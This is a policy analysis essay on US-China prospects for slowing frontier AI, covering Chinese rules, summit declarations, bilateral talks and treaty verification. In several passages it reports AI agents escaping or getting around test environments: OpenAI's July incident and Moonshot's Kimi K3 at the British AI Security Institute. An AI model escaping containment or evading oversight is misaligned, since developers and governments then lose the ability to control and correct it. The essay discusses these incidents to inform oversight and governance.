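Stricter rules could shrink a country's lead more. Suppose a developer produced two generations of models a year and had to wait 90 days, the longest wait Dario Amodei has outlined, before using each one to develop the next. The waits would take up about six months of every year, and a rival with no such rule would close a one-year lead in about two years. This assumes the developer gets nothing useful done while it waits and the rival's speed does not depend on the leader's. The United States has accused China of stealing AI technology, an accusation China calls "groundless".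 If it is true, the second assumption is doubtful, because Chinese developers partly rely on American progress and slowing the leader would slow them too.

Amodei argued in September that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. He may be right about a modest slowdown, but the argument that rivals would pull ahead is strong against a halt of several years. It is very weak against requiring developers to contain AI agents during tests or to report escapes. Complying takes little time, and these rules protect Americans from accidents at American companies whatever China does.

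### What China has done

China's binding rules on generative AI took effect on August 15, 2023, more than two months before Joe Biden signed his executive order on AI. They limit what a service may produce and what data a company may train it on. A service that could influence public opinion must go through a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. Compared with American developers, Chinese developers need something closer to a license before launching a chatbot, yet Chinese models have become serious competitors.

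These rules mainly govern what chatbots tell the public. They exempt research that a company has not offered to the public, so they probably would not cover an escape during a test, like OpenAI's in July. In May 2026 the cyberspace regulator began to address this with guidelines for AI agents, which call for developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the concern back to a framework of September 2024, whose drafters could not rule out that a future AI might copy itself and seek power. China needs such rules as much as the United States does, since in August Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the test environment of the British government's AI Security Institute.

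On November 3, Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's state planning agency, promised to speed up a comprehensive AI law and to set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. China still has no single national AI law (Caixin, 2026). Wang said developers would have to disclose safety risks and incidents, and officials would regularly review the rules and amend outdated ones, according to SBS's *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화*. The plan also includes transition periods for companies and continued support for open AI development until 2030, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*.

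If the agency keeps these promises, China will have a broader AI law than the United States. But the State Council, China's cabinet, included an AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 and then left it out in 2025. The justice minister promised faster work on the law in March 2026, and the planning agency did the same in July. No draft has appeared yet, so the law, like Britain's bill, is still only a promise.

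On October 16, China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites and apps, and would exempt technology that is already public. The controls would show that Beijing is willing to restrain its own companies, but they would limit where the technology goes rather than how fast it improves.

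In an essay published on November 16 in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, that an intelligence explosion might threaten human survival, and that no country could manage such risks alone. An American senator could quote the essay to persuade colleagues that Beijing understands the problem. Its proposals were much milder than its warnings. Qing wanted countries to build trust through work on climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and to respect each government's right to choose its own form of regulation. The essay also attacked unilateral export controls.

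Other Chinese statements openly oppose slowing down. In July, Zhong Yan argued on Qiushi's website that the answer to the Hugging Face attack was faster governance and certainly not refusing to develop AI. Thorbecke (2026) writes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Beijing has dismissed some of the American warnings as "fearmongering" and sees the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. Trump suspects the opposite, that calls to slow down are an attempt to stop American progress while the United States is "leading China by a lot".

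Either suspicion could be justified, because a slowdown would favor the United States if it froze the present gap and China if it bound only the leader. So far China has not rejected a specific offer, since no American president has publicly offered to slow down if China did the same. The third premise is a guess, and Trump's refusal to slow down makes it harder to test.

### Declarations and summits

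Governments began signing joint statements on AI risk in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. That was an achievement for a first meeting, but the declaration imposed no obligations.

| Text | Date | United States | China | Main content |
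|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Recognizes severe risks |
| Seoul ministerial statement | May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | Plans to agree on thresholds for severe risks |
| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed | Inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi declaration | February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Wider access to AI |
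| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | November 9, 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Outside testing and incident alerts |

None of these texts is binding. The two that both countries signed are among the least demanding.

The Paris Call is the most specific of the international agreements. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but agreed on no deadlines or common risk limits. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign. The companies' signatures still matter a little, because OpenAI and Anthropic can keep most of their promises without the American government's participation.

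On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He cannot compel countries to negotiate. The United States and China can each veto a binding Security Council resolution, and Trump has declared that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported. The UN can still supply agreed facts. In September, its scientific panel on AI published a brief on the July incident, concluding that stopping those agents gave no assurance that people could control more capable ones.

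The Global Call for AI Red Lines called for an agreement by the end of this month. Governments have come closest with an understanding between Trump and Xi about military decisions, which resembles the organizers' example about nuclear launches.

### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

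Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed no major military operation should start without a person involved, but VOA found no such commitment in any written statement. The new understanding covers many more weapons than the old one, but nobody has defined "major", and a later official could deny that the understanding exists.

The U.S. and Chinese leaders had already agreed in Washington in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and begin a regular dialogue, which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In a November 10 speech, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later,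 neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The day before, the Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in data centers abroad.

In his September essay, Amodei ranked possible agreements with rival governments by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have both sides test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. The understanding on military decisions belongs with the first kind. Exchanging test methods is a step toward the second, but neither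 government has promised to apply the tests, and neither has proposed a limit on recursive self-improvement.

### How rivals could check each other

A speed limit would do little if either side could cheat unnoticed. Amodei compared his proposal with Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. The best precedent for checking compliance is the treaty that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, which abolished their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Each side told the other how many it had and where. Inspectors visited the bases and watched the destruction of 2,692 missiles. In the first three years, they could also make up to 20 visits a year at short notice. Each country stationed inspectors permanently outside one of the other's factories. The inspections ended in 2001. The United States left the treaty in 2019, accusing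 Russia of deploying a banned missile.

An AI agreement would need the same parts, and few of them exist.

| What the agreement needs | Missiles under the 1987 treaty | AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Something to count | Missiles and launchers | Chips and data centers, with no agreed limit |
| Declarations | Numbers and locations | No exchange of information about training runs |
| Inspectors | Visits at short notice | Evaluators that American companies have promised to admit, none of them sent by a rival state |
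| Constant monitoring | At one factory in each country | None; the Future of Life Institute proposed reporting software in chips in 2023 |
| A channel for alerts | Special centers in Washington and Moscow | Agreed in September, with no public details |
| A way to settle disputes | A joint commission | None |

AI is harder to inspect than missiles in one important respect, because a missile has one purpose while the same chips can train a dangerous model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather. An inspector would have to find out which they were doing without seeing the weights, which neither country would show the other. An inspector counting chips would also miss improvements in algorithms.

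Inspectors could detect a large treaty violation far more reliably than a small one. The ten thousand chips that could reach the American compute threshold in a few months would use roughly 15 megawatts, no more than a large factory, and a government could hide that. The biggest training sites use many times as much power, so a secret project at the frontier would be much harder to hide. A treaty's limit should take this difference into account.

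When a company publishes a model's weights, as Moonshot and other Chinese developers often do, any government can test the model without a treaty. But these tests do not show what the company is training next.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites the 1987 inspections as evidence that enemies can check each other. Its own proposals are for laboratories and do not ask anyone to slow down. A named person would be accountable for every consequential decision, and an outside supervisor, paid from a common fund, could stop a training run or a release. Each laboratory would also publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team needed to check it. A gap between building and checking is a real problem, since OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorized traffic in May but grasped its significance only in July.

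Two of these ideas could also help governments. The supervisor's power to stop work would take effect only after a set number of laboratories had signed, so that no laboratory had to go first. A treaty between states could work the same way. A government could also publish how long its own tests take, without revealing anything about a model.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also hope that no treaty will be needed at first, because investors and customers anywhere in the world could refuse to deal with a laboratory that did not answer. That might work on companies that sell abroad, but it would have no effect on a military program, which has no customers to lose. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that only legislation would bind an unwilling developer.

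### What would settle the question

A signed agreement with inspections would refute the claim that China will never accept limits. A smaller step would also refute it, such as China and the United States letting each other's experts watch a test of an unreleased model. If China were documented refusing a specific, reciprocal offer, that would be strong evidence for the claim. Refusing to stop while the United States carried on would not be evidence for it, since Trump would refuse the same terms.

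Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami this month, but the alert channel may show sooner than any summit whether the two countries can share bad news about their own companies. If a Chinese or American model breaks out of a test in 2027 and the other government learns of it through the channel within days, they will have shown that they can. If it learns from the press, a treaty that relies on honest declarations will look much further away.

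The effects of slowing alone are easier to observe, because Anthropic has delayed its next flagship model while its competitors continue. Six weeks at one company is limited evidence. If Anthropic waits longer and keeps its position, the claim that nobody can pause alone without losing too much will be harder to defend, but if it falls behind, its rivals will have a good argument for never trying.
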